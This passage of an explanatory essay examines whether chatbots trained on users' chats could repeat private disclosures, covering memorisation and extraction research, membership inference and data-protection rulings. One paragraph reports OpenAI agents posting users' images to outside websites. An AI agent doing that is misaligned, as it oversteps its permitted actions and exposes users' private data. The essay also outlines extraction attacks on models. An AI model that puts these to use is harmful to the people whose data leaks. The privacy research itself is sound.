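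The most realistic simulator was UserLM, which its developers had trained on WildChat. Some of the test conversations also came from WildChat, which gave UserLM an advantage, but it makes sense that training on real users' messages helps a model write like them. Better synthetic conversations may therefore still require real ones, though from fewer people, and the simulator could repeat something it learned from them.

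Simulated distress is especially hard to check for realism. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test with simulated users, cautions against relying on clinicians' ratings of realism, because clinicians may know therapy transcripts best and people are usually more direct with chatbots. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression behave differently from real ones.

Stamatis and colleagues then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had opted in to research. A language model searched them for signs of suicide or self-harm, and two psychologists read roughly 340 that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not. In three of those, a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the last message. Another user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. Ash's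 conversational model interpreted the code correctly, but the classifier missed it when the user later mentioned only the symbols. A test writer could easily add such a code to a synthetic test now, but probably wouldn't have thought of it beforehand.

The researchers compare these few failures with the much higher failure rates on published test sets, and conclude that simulated tests may misjudge real performance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they ran Ash on the test sets without its separate safety classifier and counted harmful or overly direct answers. In real use, they examined the whole system and counted missing crisis resources.

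The evidence favours using generated messages for most testing, with a smaller set of real conversations to check whether the results hold. The real conversations should come from people who specifically agreed to that use, ideally when they were not in crisis. Stamatis and colleagues' study comes close to this, but its search flagged 800 conversations and no clinician read the other 19,200, so some risks may have been missed. If clinicians had read a random 300 of those 19,200 and found no risk, they could have been 95% confident only that fewer than about 1%, or 192 conversations, contained one. A tighter estimate would require reading the private conversations of many more people who had shown no sign of danger.

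## Whether a trained model can repeat what a user told it

Suppose Joanne left the training setting on, and the company trained a later model on her chat. If somebody else then asked that model about panic attacks at work, it might output her school, her sertraline and her husband's name. For that to happen, the model's parameters would have to retain those details, and the other person would have to type something that led the model to output them.

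A model memorises a training example when its parameters store the example so that someone can reproduce or detect it. Extraction is getting the model to output such an example. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. It can succeed on a text the model would never output, because it only looks for signs that the model predicts the text better than it would if it had not been trained on that text.

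### Leaks that do not come from training

A chatbot can bring up Joanne's panic attacks without having memorised anything, because the company's software adds her saved memories to the model's input when she opens a new chat. If she deletes them, the model no longer receives them. A chatbot that searches the web or a company's files likewise copies from documents that somebody could delete.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives an example of a leak from a memory record. A test user's record included a divorce, therapy sessions and a suspended licence, and the prompt asked for a message to a team leader requesting a different project. The original model left the private matters out, but a version that had gone through further, harmless-looking training included some of them. The details came from the record, and the extra training changed how the model used it.

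Stored files can also leak. The security news site Cybernews found that the AI platform 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody confirmed that a criminal had taken them. Anyone who did take them would have whole conversations, far more than extraction from a model usually yields.

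In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some agents working in its internal training and testing systems had sent data to outside websites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI found 53 instances in which an agent had posted an image from a ChatGPT user to an image-hosting site. The links were unlisted, and some of the images were still online when the article appeared. All came from users who had not opted out of training. Not opting out did expose those users, but this happened because agents copied files, not because a model reproduced the images from its parameters.

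### How researchers measure memorisation

Asking a chatbot what it has memorised doesn't work, because chatbots invent plausible answers. Researchers instead plant a random string in the training data and check for it afterwards. The measure they use is exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "My reference number is 604817395" to the training text. After training, the researcher ranks all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by how probable the model makes each one. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, which is still strong evidence that the model stored something. A number that was not in the training text would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

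The planted string has to be random. If the researcher instead ranked 16 antidepressants as endings to "My doctor put me on", a model that had never processed Joanne's message might well rank sertraline first, because doctors prescribe it so often. Sertraline's exposure would then be 4 bits, the maximum, but that would only be evidence of what doctors prescribe.

Researchers measure extraction by giving a model the openings of texts from its training data and counting how many it continues word for word. A common version uses 50 tokens as the opening and requires the next 50 to match. Joanne's message is about 100 tokens long, and its first 50 include the panic attacks, the sertraline and Darren's name, so anyone running this test on it would have to type in those details before the model generated anything.

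Extraction has a weakness as a measure, too. A model can complete a sum it never processed in training, and a determined tester can get a model to output almost any text, so a match isn't always a memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by comparing the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. For a training text x, the unintended memorisation in bits is

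log₂(p_trained(x) ÷ p_reference(x))

when that number is positive, and zero otherwise. If the reference model gives "sertraline" a probability of 0.20 at that point in Joanne's message and the trained model gives it 0.22, the model has memorised about 0.14 bits. If "Darren" goes from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2, it has memorised about 10 bits. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a name matters more than a common drug.

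### Early results

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the exposure metric in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and recovered credit card and social security numbers from a small model trained on old company emails. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini's group extracted more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained people's names and phone numbers, and some came from a single training document. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), the group found that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete at least 1% of its training data when given the opening of a text. The share rose with model size, the number of copies of a text and the length of the opening.

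In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which had seemed to repeat very little of its training data. For about $200, they got it to output more than 10,000 passages from that data, including real people's contact details. The passages came from the public web, not from other users' chats.

### How much a model can store

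Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise in total. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model gains on them is memorisation. They increased the number of strings until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. On ordinary text, models also memorised until they reached capacity, then began to replace memorised specifics with general patterns.

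Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar procedure with small models and random labels and gets about 0.8 bits.

The differences between these estimates matter little for Joanne. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Joanne's message would get about a fifth of a bit, less than the one bit needed to store a yes-or-no answer. At 0.8 bits per parameter, her message would get about 0.04 bits.

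But those are averages, and a model doesn't use its capacity evenly across its training data. Storing a nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, or the capacity of eight or nine parameters out of 8 billion. The capacity limit prevents a model from memorising most of its training data, but it doesn't rule out memorising any particular message.

The calculation also comes out very differently when the training set is small. Developers often adapt a model by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 2 million parameters, trained on 1,000 conversations, would have room for at least 4,000 bits per conversation, while a message like Joanne's probably needs a few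 hundred.

An adapter with enough capacity to memorize a string may still not do so, because repetition matters too. On several other models in the experiment, including a 0.5-billion-parameter one from the same family, the adapter trained on the largest set of random strings had not fully learned any of them after 16,000 training steps. It had learned what random strings generally look like. The measure doesn't count strings that an adapter has only partly learned.

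### Whether a test can detect that a chat was used

Membership inference is easier than extraction, at least in principle, because the tester already has the text. The best tests take a lot of computation because the tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half of the models have trained on any given text. The tester then checks whether the target model's predictions on that text are more like those of the models that trained on it or those of the models that didn't.

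Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models on web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test. They scored the tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

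When each model had processed every text once, as is common in large training runs, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. It was 0.547 at 489 million parameters and 0.553 at just over a billion. Larger models were not consistently more at risk, because they trained on proportionally more text. When a 44-million-parameter model processed half as much text twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

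These results may overstate the risk for a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens of training text per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention had 1,875. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to test reliably whether an average text was included. But texts that came late in training tended to be easier to detect in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, and Joanne's message would come late because fine-tuning on chats follows pretraining.

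Such a test is close to useless to Darren if he is prying into Joanne's life, because he would need her exact message, which would already tell him about the sertraline. Users who want to prove that a company trained on their chats would gain most from a reliable test. They can't run this one because it requires the target model's design and a large pool of similar training text, and the companies don't publish either.

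### Fine-tuning data and conversations

Developers fine-tune on far fewer texts than they use in pretraining, and there is now direct evidence that models output some of them. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports tests on OLMo 2, which was fine-tuned on example answers, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The developers of both models had published the data they used after pretraining. The researchers prompted each model to generate many texts and searched the published data for the closest match to each. Many were copies or near-copies of training examples.

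The reinforcement-learning result is more surprising. That kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to predict the question, which should have protected the questions. Joanne's message would take the place of the question. If developers count only the reply's tokens in fine-tuning, her words are safer than the chatbot's, but this experiment suggests that a model might still repeat them.

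The experiment could only use models whose training data is public, because searching for matches requires a copy of the training set. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same search on those companies' models.

Few tests use conversations, and most of those are about bookings. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) reports fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels and similar services. The researchers treated each customer's preferences, such as price range, area and food, as the secret. They hid one or two of these preferences and had the model choose the missing details from a list of candidates. The model often chose what the customer had said. It did so less often when the researchers trained it on synthetic dialogues that followed the same procedure without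 the customers' details.

That test is easier than real extraction, since the model picks from a list and the tester supplies the rest of the dialogue. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the tester has none of the conversation and supplies at most a fragment of the customer's request, such as an expensive restaurant. The model counts as having memorised the rest if it adds the same details as the training data, such as Chinese food and the north of town. But the number of cuisines and areas is limited, so the model can also guess them correctly. Morris and colleagues' reference model would help to distinguish guessing from memorisation.

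There appears to be no published test of this kind on health conversations, and the booking results carry over only in part. A sentence about a small school and a husband who would use a diagnosis in an argument is much harder to guess than "Chinese, north". A model would therefore have to store more of it to repeat it, and a match would be much stronger evidence that the model had stored it.

### One conversation, or the same story fifty times

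If Joanne sends her message once, and the company mixes it into trillions of tokens of pretraining data, the model is very unlikely to repeat it. The model has very little capacity to store each message, and a stranger would have to prompt it with something close to her own words. It is likely to learn only that sertraline can make people feel worse at first, which it could learn from any patient leaflet.

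Joanne's message is also unusual, which increases the risk. Training pushes a model to store what its general patterns can't predict, and they predict "panic attacks" far better than they predict a music teacher's fear of taking sick leave. Companies often remove duplicate texts before training, which lowers the risk for repeated passages but not for a message that appears only once.

The company might also use a message many times even if she sent it only once. Project Lily's ratings, for example, can yield several comparisons from one message. The reward model trained on them returns only a number, so it can't recite her message, but developers may also train the chatbot on the same message repeatedly in reinforcement learning. Repeated use in a small training set encourages memorisation most.

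Suppose instead that Joanne returns to the subject in fifty chats over a winter. Software that removes identical texts would keep all fifty, since she words the story differently each time. The model would then process Darren, the school and the sertraline together fifty times, and might link them without being able to reproduce any single chat. An extraction test that looks for exact wording would miss that link. If the training data also included what the memory feature added to each chat, one entry about her panic attacks could appear word for word in all fifty.

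Membership inference becomes more powerful too. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that because the signal from any one text is weak, recent work pools many texts to ask whether a whole set was in the training data. As a rough guide, suppose that the test has an AUC of 0.55 on each chat, that the scores follow bell curves, and that the chats behave independently. The AUC for fifty chats taken together is

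Φ(√50 × Φ⁻¹(0.55)) ≈ 0.81

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fifty chats about the same marriage aren't independent, so the true figure could be well above or below this. But a test that barely beats guessing on one message could become fairly good at telling whether a company had trained on a person's whole history.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. It would deal with this only if developers applied the limit to all fifty chats together, as one person's data, rather than to each chat separately.

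### What a failed extraction proves

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this evidence is. Morris and colleagues' results support the view that models are very unlikely to repeat one-off chats, because they have too little capacity to memorize most of their training data. Hayes and colleagues' results also support this view, since the researchers couldn't reliably tell which texts a model had trained on, even with thousands of reference models and full knowledge of the training setup.

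The opposing view is that a model may have memorised training data even if attempts to extract it fail. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that chatbot models rarely output training data under the standard tests but can still contain it. It describes experiments in which researchers gave ChatGPT further training through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the altered model output pieces of *New York Times* articles that OpenAI had trained on earlier. According to the essay, the same approach would very plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in the leading models.

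Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test could detect that a text was in the training data and whether researchers could extract the text from the model. So a company that finds little with one kind of test can't conclude that the other would find little too.

The second group is right that extraction results only set a minimum on what a model has memorised. Researchers thought ChatGPT repeated little of its training data until a 2023 paper showed otherwise with a better method. But newspaper articles are a poor guide to private chats, because repetition is the best-supported cause of memorisation. An article can appear on the web many times, in copies and quotations, while Joanne's message has one copy. The altered ChatGPT was also a different model from the one the public uses, so its output shows what was stored, not what an ordinary user would see.

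The case for low risk is good for a message that a company uses once in pretraining, but much weaker for a small fine-tuning set or a long history from one user. A company could measure the difference by inventing intimate chats, giving each a random number, and adding some to the training data once and others fifty times. It could then publish the exposure of each number without putting any real user at risk. This requires access that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have and outsiders don't.

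### Whether it has happened

A search of news coverage up to late 2026 found no confirmed case of a consumer chatbot repeating another user's private chat from its training. The closest case is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that replied with sentences taken from a database of people's private messages rather than repeating them from its training.

If a model did repeat a user's disclosure, it would be hard to confirm. A stranger who got a reply about a music teacher with a husband called Darren would assume the chatbot had made her up, and would usually be right. Joanne would never see the reply. Only the company could compare it with the training data, and it would need a reason to check.

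In 2026 several researchers suspected that AI companies had learned from their unpublished work, but such suspicions are difficult to settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on a fluid dynamics problem with Levent Alpöge, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In September OpenAI solved the closely related Navier–Stokes problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on their sessions and got no answer. He says he is not accusing anyone.

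OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It adds that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. A day later, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That statement is firmer, but the project lasted much longer than two months.

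Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, has a similar complaint about a proof that OpenAI announced in August. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he had worked on related questions in ChatGPT for months and turned off training only on 29 June. An OpenAI researcher told him that his exchanges had neither entered the training data nor been available to the system. Thom thinks the reply addressed only the second point, but he doesn't claim to have proof. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) reports that a biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, raised the same worry about drafts he had shared with Claude. Anthropic answered that Claude was not trained on user transcripts. As reported, that denial goes further than the company's consumer terms, which allow training on chats while the user's setting is on.

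These researchers fear that a model absorbed an idea, which none of the measures above would detect. A proof strategy can reappear in entirely different words, and a competitor who thought of it independently would produce the same evidence. Joanne has less to fear, since nobody gains by learning in general terms that a teacher was anxious. But like the researchers, she stands out from ordinary use. Research POP notes that this happens when a few people discuss an unusual problem, so privacy protections designed for large populations may not protect them well.

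The software developer Simon Willison used to ask whether a password-like key that slipped into one of his coding sessions could come back to another user. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) writes that somebody at OpenAI called this the "regurgitation" problem and assured him that the company took great pains to prevent it, but would not describe how. A key has a fixed format, so a company can search for keys before training and block them in replies. It could do the same with phone numbers, but it would struggle to write a rule that recognised Joanne's story.

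## What data-protection authorities and courts have decided

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company trained a model on a particular chat, so users depend on regulators and courts that can demand an answer. In the EU, those regulators and courts apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Each country has its own data-protection authority, and the authority where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases involving that company. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

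### What the GDPR requires for Joanne's message

Suppose Joanne lives in Ireland. Her message is personal data, meaning information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or by combining details. If OpenAI removes her email address but someone could still identify her from her job and school, the message is still personal data.

A company needs a legal ground for each thing it does with personal data. To answer Joanne's question, it can rely on its contract with her. To train a later model on her message, it needs either her consent or "legitimate interests", the ground Google uses. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for legitimate interests. The company must name a lawful, specific and real interest. It must need the data for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. And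 the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

The first step is easy, since the EDPB gives developing a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest. The second step, showing that the data is necessary, is harder. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, the company doesn't need Joanne's message. A company could defend using some real chats, because tests on them reveal failures that tests on generated chats miss. It would have more trouble defending the use of every chat from everyone who left a data-sharing setting on.

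The third step depends partly on whether Joanne could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB says a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, especially a child's. Tran and colleagues' respondents mostly didn't believe their chats would stay private, and companies could argue from this that users expect such uses. But it would be strange if people lost legal protection because they had learned to distrust the company.

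Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, a company must state its purposes when it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible one. Joanne wrote to find out about a drug, but the rule does little to help her if the company's policy already listed training as a purpose. It matters more when a company decides to train on chats it collected under an older policy.

The strictest rule covers special-category data, which includes data about health, sex life, religion and political opinion. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing such data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The exception that best fits Joanne's panic attacks and sertraline is explicit consent, which she can't give by leaving a setting unchanged. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't apply because she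 told only a chatbot.

The EDPB points out that the Court of Justice applied the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data broadly in the Meta case. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The court also held that the ban applies whether or not the company was looking for sensitive information. Read literally, this would make it unlawful to train on EU users' chats in bulk without their explicit consent, because any large batch of chats contains health details. The Italian, Irish and German cases on AI training have not applied the ban this broadly.

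When the company collects Joanne's data, it must tell her how it will use the data and what kinds of recipients will get it. She can object to a use based on legitimate interests for reasons specific to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB suggests that companies offer an unconditional opt-out before they start using the data, which is roughly what the switches in ChatGPT and Claude provide. Joanne can also ask the company to erase her data. A company doesn't have to tell Darren that it holds information about him if that would take disproportionate effort.

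Erasure is straightforward for a stored chat. For a trained model, it depends on whether the model contains her data at all.

### When a trained model still contains personal data

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that it doesn't, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set and that the model outputs such data in answer to a query, whether or not the user meant to get it. Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

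The EDPB set no numerical threshold. For Joanne's message, a model that processed it once in pretraining would probably pass, while a small adapter trained on 1,000 conversations might well fail. The EDPB also mentions membership inference, but it's unclear how it would treat a test that identifies a training text only slightly more often than chance. The company must supply the evidence. Regulators would be wise to ask for several kinds of test, because one can miss what another finds.

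If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict what it does with the data, or make it erase some or all of the dataset. They can also order it to erase the model, if that is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a milder remedy. Another company that uses the model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

But if the company makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it. A regulator can still fine the company for the earlier breach, but the company can keep selling the model. This could reward a company that breaks the rules and then anonymizes its model. The alternative is to make the company destroy a model that no longer puts anyone at risk, so the EDPB's approach is defensible as long as the fines are large enough to deter breaches.

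The EDPB wrote Opinion 28/2024 to guide regulators in their own cases. The opinion expressly does not analyse special-category data or whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, which are two of the most important issues for intimate chats.

### Italy's cases against OpenAI and Replika

Italy was the first country to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. ChatGPT names chats after their subject, so a title could reveal something private. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, then temporarily banned the service. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced an age check and a training opt-out, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

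In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not properly reported the March fault, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no age checks.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court considered only the first, that Italy had no jurisdiction. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine. The Garante argued that it could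 still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition. The court held that an open case passes to the lead authority, here the Irish one, whatever kind of breach it concerns, unless there is already a final decision.

The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training on personal data. That question passes to Ireland. The rule spares companies from having several national authorities pursue them over the same conduct, but it also lets a company launch a product across Europe, wait for an investigation, and then open an office in another country to move the case there. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, written the day after the judgment, notes that no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, although an official at one of them had told its author shortly after the Italian fine that a decision on OpenAI was ready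 and would appear soon.

The Garante's case against Replika is closer to Joanne's situation. Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it from using Italians' data in February 2023, and in 2025 fined Luka €5 million because it had not identified a legal ground for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age checks. The fine doesn't settle whether a company may train on what people tell a companion chatbot, but the Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model, which bears on that question. OpenAI's successful argument would help Luka only if Luka had a recognised EU base.

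### Meta's public posts and the Cologne court

In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, de-identification, and filters on the model's output. The Irish authority also took X to court in August 2024 over its use of public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

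On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no milder method that would work as well. It gave weight to the posts being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. Meta also planned to remove names and contact details. The ruling against the group, the Verbraucherzentrale North Rhine-Westphalia, was provisional and based on a quick examination of the case. German law allows no further appeal in such urgent proceedings.

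The court also had to address the Article 9 ban, because public posts mention illness. It reasoned that people who post publicly about their own health have made the information public themselves. For other people mentioned in posts, it read the ban narrowly, as applying only once the person asked Meta to remove the information. Under the Court of Justice's broader reading, a single post about someone else's illness would seem to be enough to trigger the ban.

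Little of this reasoning applies to Joanne. Her message was never public, and neither she nor Darren could have made it private to keep it out of training. If a court applied the Cologne reasoning to chats, the company would lose its best argument, that the information was already public. The narrow reading for third parties would help the company in Darren's case, because he can't ask for removal if he doesn't know the chat mentions him.

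### Pseudonymous chats and the duty to inform

The case most relevant to human review arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which couldn't link the codes to people. Some of the commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

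In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person's opinions are personal data about that person. It also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and the court judged it from that organisation's position. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it still had this duty even though Deloitte, which received the coded comments, did not know. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide the remaining points.

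This ruling is the basis for Constantin's argument that OpenAI had to tell users about Project Lily's reviewers. The parallel is close and the argument seems right, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rule. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of individual firms, so compliance depends on whether "trusted service providers" was specific enough for readers to understand that contractors would rate their conversations. The EDPB's view of privacy policies suggests that a phrase can satisfy the duty to inform even if users still don't really expect their data to be used that way.

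EU users could complain about Project Lily to their own national authority instead of relying on the proposed US class action. That authority would normally pass the case to Ireland's. Because Project Lily is still running, Ireland's authority wouldn't have to establish how the company behaved three years ago, unlike in the case it inherited from Italy.

### Lee Luda

The fullest decisions on training with private conversations come from South Korea. Scatter Lab ran a relationship-advice app called Science of Love, which analysed conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Kim (2021) reports that the app had 2.3 million downloads and that Scatter Lab had advertised its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations.

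In late 2020 Scatter Lab used this material to launch Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Then it began to include people's names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers, and users of the advice app learned that the company had used their messages to build it.

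According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, or more than 15,000 per user. It had also built a separate database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and programmed Lee Luda to reply by choosing one of them.

A chatbot like Lee Luda usually scores each stored message by how well it would follow the conversation so far and sends the highest-scoring one. If somebody asked Lee Luda where she lived, the highest-scoring message might be one in which a real woman had told her boyfriend her address. Its developer, Scatter Lab, could have stopped these leaks by deleting the messages, or made them much less likely by removing names, addresses and numbers. South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that the company had made no effort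 to delete or encrypt such details in the training messages.

If Scatter Lab's database had contained Joanne's message, "My doctor put me on sertraline," Lee Luda might have sent it to a stranger who asked how she was. The stranger would probably have taken it for fiction. Replies containing real people's details, such as a bank account number, probably revealed that Lee Luda was reusing real messages.

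The PIPC also found that Scatter Lab had posted 1,431 real KakaoTalk messages alongside its models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and information about people's gender and relationships. Scatter Lab apologised for the post and promised to delete the data of users who didn't want it used for training. It insisted that there was "no legal issue" with the consent it had obtained, according to The Asia Business Daily.

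That consent was a clause in the app's login terms that mentioned "New Service Development". In April 2021 the PIPC ruled that nobody could have worked out from this phrase that their messages would be used to develop a chatbot. It found eight violations, including the collection of data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports penalties of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, along with an order for corrective measures. The penalties totaled about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each user whose messages trained the model.

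Users also sued Scatter Lab, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. It rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was scientific research that needed no consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per person. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported in July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed.

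The awards went only to the people who sued. If all 600,000 users had received the minimum award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the regulator's penalty. Such lawsuits could deter companies far more than the penalty did, if the ruling is upheld on appeal and enough people join.

Typically, only one person in a KakaoTalk conversation submitted it to the app. The partners and friends on the other side, like Darren, had not agreed to anything, so the consent clause couldn't have covered them, however clearly Scatter Lab had written it.

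Chatbot companies could argue that their position is different. They say openly that they train on chats, they offer an opt-out, and they use the chats to improve the same service in which people wrote them. Scatter Lab used intimate messages from an advice app to build a different product. These differences are real, but Joanne learns little more from "Improve the model for everyone" than Scatter Lab's users did from "New Service Development", and she has to find it in the settings.

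### The United States

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies only to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, companies that process medical claims, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If Joanne lived in Ohio, HIPAA would cover her doctor's note about sertraline but not the same sentence in a consumer chatbot. If a hospital bought a chatbot for its patients, the chatbot's provider would normally have to sign a HIPAA contract, and HIPAA would cover its handling of those chats.

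The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive, which mostly means companies that break their promises. In 2023 it accused the online therapy service BetterHelp of promising to keep health information private and then sharing users' data with Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and agreed not to share health data for advertising. The FTC brought a similar case that year against GoodRx, a prescription discount service.

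Other FTC orders have made companies delete models. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms developed from children's data the company had collected unlawfully. South Korea's PIPC used the same remedy in January 2025, when it ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers, in a case about unlawful transfers of data abroad.

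The closest American parallel to Project Lily is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring, an Amazon company that makes home security cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, including some recorded in bedrooms and bathrooms, and had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in a separate case that year over children's voice recordings that Alexa had kept. It also agreed not to use recordings to improve its products after people had asked it to delete them.

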